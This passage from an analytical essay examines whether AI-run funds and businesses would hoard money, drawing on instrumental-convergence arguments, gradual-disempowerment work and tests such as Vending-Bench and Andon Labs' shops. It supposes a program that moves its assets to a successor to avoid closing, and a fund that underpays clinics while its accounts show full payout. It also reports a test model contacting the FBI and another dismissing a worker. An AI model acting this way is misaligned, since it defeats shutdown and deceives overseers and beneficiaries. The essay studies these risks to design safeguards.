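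In Fisman and Hubbard's account, wary donors limit how much a charity saves. An AI-run business needs no donors, so it avoids this limit. Customers who like the price have little reason to ask where the profit goes.

### Whether most goals favour gathering resources

A program might accumulate money without any personal motive, because money helps with almost any goal. A program that must cure a disease and one that must preserve a language could both use another $10 million. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) predicted that any sufficiently advanced AI system would tend to acquire resources and avoid harm to itself unless its designers counteracted these tendencies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally in 2012 that many intelligent agents will probably pursue means such as survival and resources, because these would help them achieve a wide range of goals. Philosophers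 call this claim instrumental convergence.

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent need not pursue everything that would be useful to it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To predict a catastrophe, one must also show that AI systems would seek power to an extreme degree, and he finds that the leading arguments don't show this.

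A fund that keeps money it could have spent usually breaks no law and harms nobody it can identify, so the scruples that prevent a bank robbery may not prevent hoarding. Thorstad's objection is therefore strong against the prediction that AI will disempower humanity but fairly weak against the prediction that a lawful fund will grow too large.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also disputes the modest prediction. He asks which choices an agent with random desires would probably make, and finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his own ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time. Similarly, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by gathering resources first. Gallow does find a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later, and keeping choices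 open is a common reason for boards to invest a surplus. He acknowledges that some of his results depend on which decisions the agent faces.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much. Suppose an agent can either keep outcomes A and B open or keep A, B and C open. Keeping all three open is never worse, whatever the agent's goals, and it is better a third of the time if each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. A fund deciding whether to spend now or wait faces the same kind of choice if waiting would let it make next year every grant that it could make now.

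But an organization that waits until next year to spend loses the chance to feed someone who is hungry today, even though waiting makes other outcomes possible. In such cases, predicting whether an agent will spend or wait requires knowing its goals. Tarsney thinks the theory predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and few funds have that chance.

A real fund would have instructions rather than random desires, and their wording probably matters more than the general theory. A program that must preserve a language forever has a much better reason to save than one that must feed a town this winter. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that reasoning like Bostrom's needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Whoever writes the instructions has the same problem, because if any increase in the chance of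 a cure counts as progress, a larger portfolio might count too.

### Institutions that stop depending on people

An AI-run institution could also neglect people even if none of its AI systems sought resources. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI systems supply these instead, institutions could drift away from human interests even though each system does what its operator asked. The paper compares this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens because they need less tax from them.

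A large endowment is a little like oil revenue, because it makes an institution less dependent on other people for money. Private endowments helped free Harvard from the Massachusetts legislature. But even a very rich university needs professors and students, who can complain or leave. Galle's study of foundations that lost their last donor comes closest to measuring what happens when an institution no longer answers to someone it once depended on. Grants fell modestly, but these foundations still had human managers and a legal minimum payout, and an AI-run organization might have neither.

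*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But an ownerless organization could hoard money without that progress, since universities built their endowments without advanced technology.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting which assets AI systems may own and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such limits to be temporary, because the more value is lost to a limit, the stronger the incentive to get around it. A country that acts alone could also fall behind others economically, a problem similar to the one LoPucki describes in his argument about competition for company charters.

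### Tests of businesses run by AI

Researchers have mostly tested whether AI systems can run a business at all. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, had AI models operate a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered products by email and set prices. The score was the model's final net worth, counting unsold stock at its wholesale price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs but sold nothing in its worst one. The one person who tried the task finished with $844.

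In the run with the highest net worth, the model kept ordering products instead of restocking the machine from storage. Backlund and Petersson saw this as a sign of mismanagement. The scoring did not penalize this, because it valued a can of soda in storage at its purchase price. In another run, the model wrongly concluded that the business had failed and declared it closed. When the daily fee continued, the model tried to contact the FBI.

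Those models are old, and later tests used real shops. Claude ran a shop in Anthropic's office in 2025, with instructions that included "Your task is to generate profits", according to Willison in *Project Vend*. Employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a loss. In a second phase, Anthropic used a newer model and added an AI "chief executive" to supervise it. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, though The Decoder called the results mixed.

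In 2026 Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 and a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders wanted to learn what such an agent can handle, not to profit from retail. After four months Luna had lost $62,000, about $30,000 of it on rent. It had approved every request for time off, even when the shop had to close for lack of staff, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*.

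In August, Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. Andon Labs also put an agent in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports success after two weeks, but that is too short to show much.

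In the real shops, money went to customers and staff who asked for it. This looks more like Glaeser's account of nonprofits that serve their own staff than like hoarding. No program in these tests was given a large surplus and asked to distribute it. *AutoVend* (2026), which reviews similar tests with simulated online shops, a supermarket and vending machines, finds that businesses in them are scored mainly on their accumulated economic outcome. Training models to do well on such tests might therefore teach them to finish with as much as possible. Nobody has shown that such training would affect how a model handles a charity's money.

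### Four checks on an invented fund

The measures researchers used on nonprofits could also be used to check an AI-run fund. In this hypothetical example, a program runs a translation business through a memberless company. Its instructions require it to pay rural clinics 10 percent of the value of its holdings at the start of each year. The example assumes that the business earns exactly what the fund pays out, so only investment results change the holdings. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

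| Year | Holdings at start | Investment gain or loss | Payment required | Payment made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | +5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 75 | −10 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 65 | +15 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 80 | −8 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 72 | +18 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The fund ends the fifth year with $90 million. Suppose it has the same volatility as the museum in the earlier example and the same annual revenue and expenses, $20 million each. Core and colleagues' equation then gives an expected reserve of about $55 million, so the excess is about $35 million.

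That equation describes charities of the 1990s, which had staff and buildings, whereas a program can cut its costs quickly by renting fewer computers. If the fund only had to be able to pay the clinics $7.2 million a year for three years without any income, it would need about $22 million, and the excess would be $68 million. The founder should choose the model of need before the fund starts, because almost any model chosen later would look like an excuse for the fund's size.

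If the expected reserve stays at $55 million, the excess persists, at $15 million, $20 million, $10 million, $25 million and $17 million at the start of successive years. A sensible permanent reserve would also persist, but it should help the fund keep paying the clinics after a loss. This fund cut its payments in both years when it lost money.

The fund also responded unequally to gains and losses. It paid $2.5 million and $2 million less than its rule required in the bad years and exactly the required amount in the good ones. Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern at universities whose payout rules they knew. Two bad years would prove little about a university, but a founder could test the program on thousands of simulated gains and losses before giving it any money. These tests would be better evidence than researchers have had about trustees, if the program behaves the same way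 with real money.

The last thing to check is how much money reaches the clinics. Suppose that $4.5 million of the fifth year's payment bought computing power to predict which clinics would run short of medicine, and that the translation business used the same computers. The clinics received only $2.7 million, which is 13.5 percent of the fund's expenses and 3.75 percent of its holdings at the start of the year. The fund's accounts would still show a payout of 10 percent. The difference would appear in the clinics' records but not in the measure Core and colleagues used, which relied on what charities reported as program spending.

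### Rules for getting the money out

The founder or a legislature could set a minimum payout. Organizations tend to treat such a minimum as a target, as many Canadian foundations did, and American foundations can meet theirs by paying a donor-advised fund. A program could similarly pay another company that a copy of the program controls. A minimum for AI-run funds would therefore need to count only money that reaches recipients outside the program's control, and to exclude the program's own computing costs.

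Somebody must also be able to enforce the floor. The founder could let the clinics sue for missed payments and keep what they recover, which would give them a financial reason to watch the fund. A purpose trust's enforcer usually has no such reason. But the clinics might also sue over sensible reserves, and the fund would then spend money on lawyers instead of medicine. Limiting their claim to payments the rule required, $4.5 million over the five years in the example, would avoid most arguments about the right size of the reserve.

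An end date would settle those arguments, because the fund would have to pay out everything. John M. Olin's foundation closed much as he intended, but his trustees shared his aim. Omohundro's argument about self-protection implies that a program whose goal extends beyond the end date would have a reason to avoid closing. It might transfer its assets to a successor shortly before the date. The program is more likely to close on time if its goal ends by then, as the milk delivery does, and if a human trustee controls the bank account during the final years.

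Disclosure helps the clinics enforce the other rules, but the growth of Ensign Peak's portfolio since it became public suggests that disclosure does little by itself. A program could probably also set up shell companies like Ensign Peak's in an afternoon. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much AI systems spend without supervision, which would help regulators follow the economy as a whole. For a single fund, the most useful disclosure would be the figures in the table and the name of every recipient, so that each clinic could check whether it received its share.
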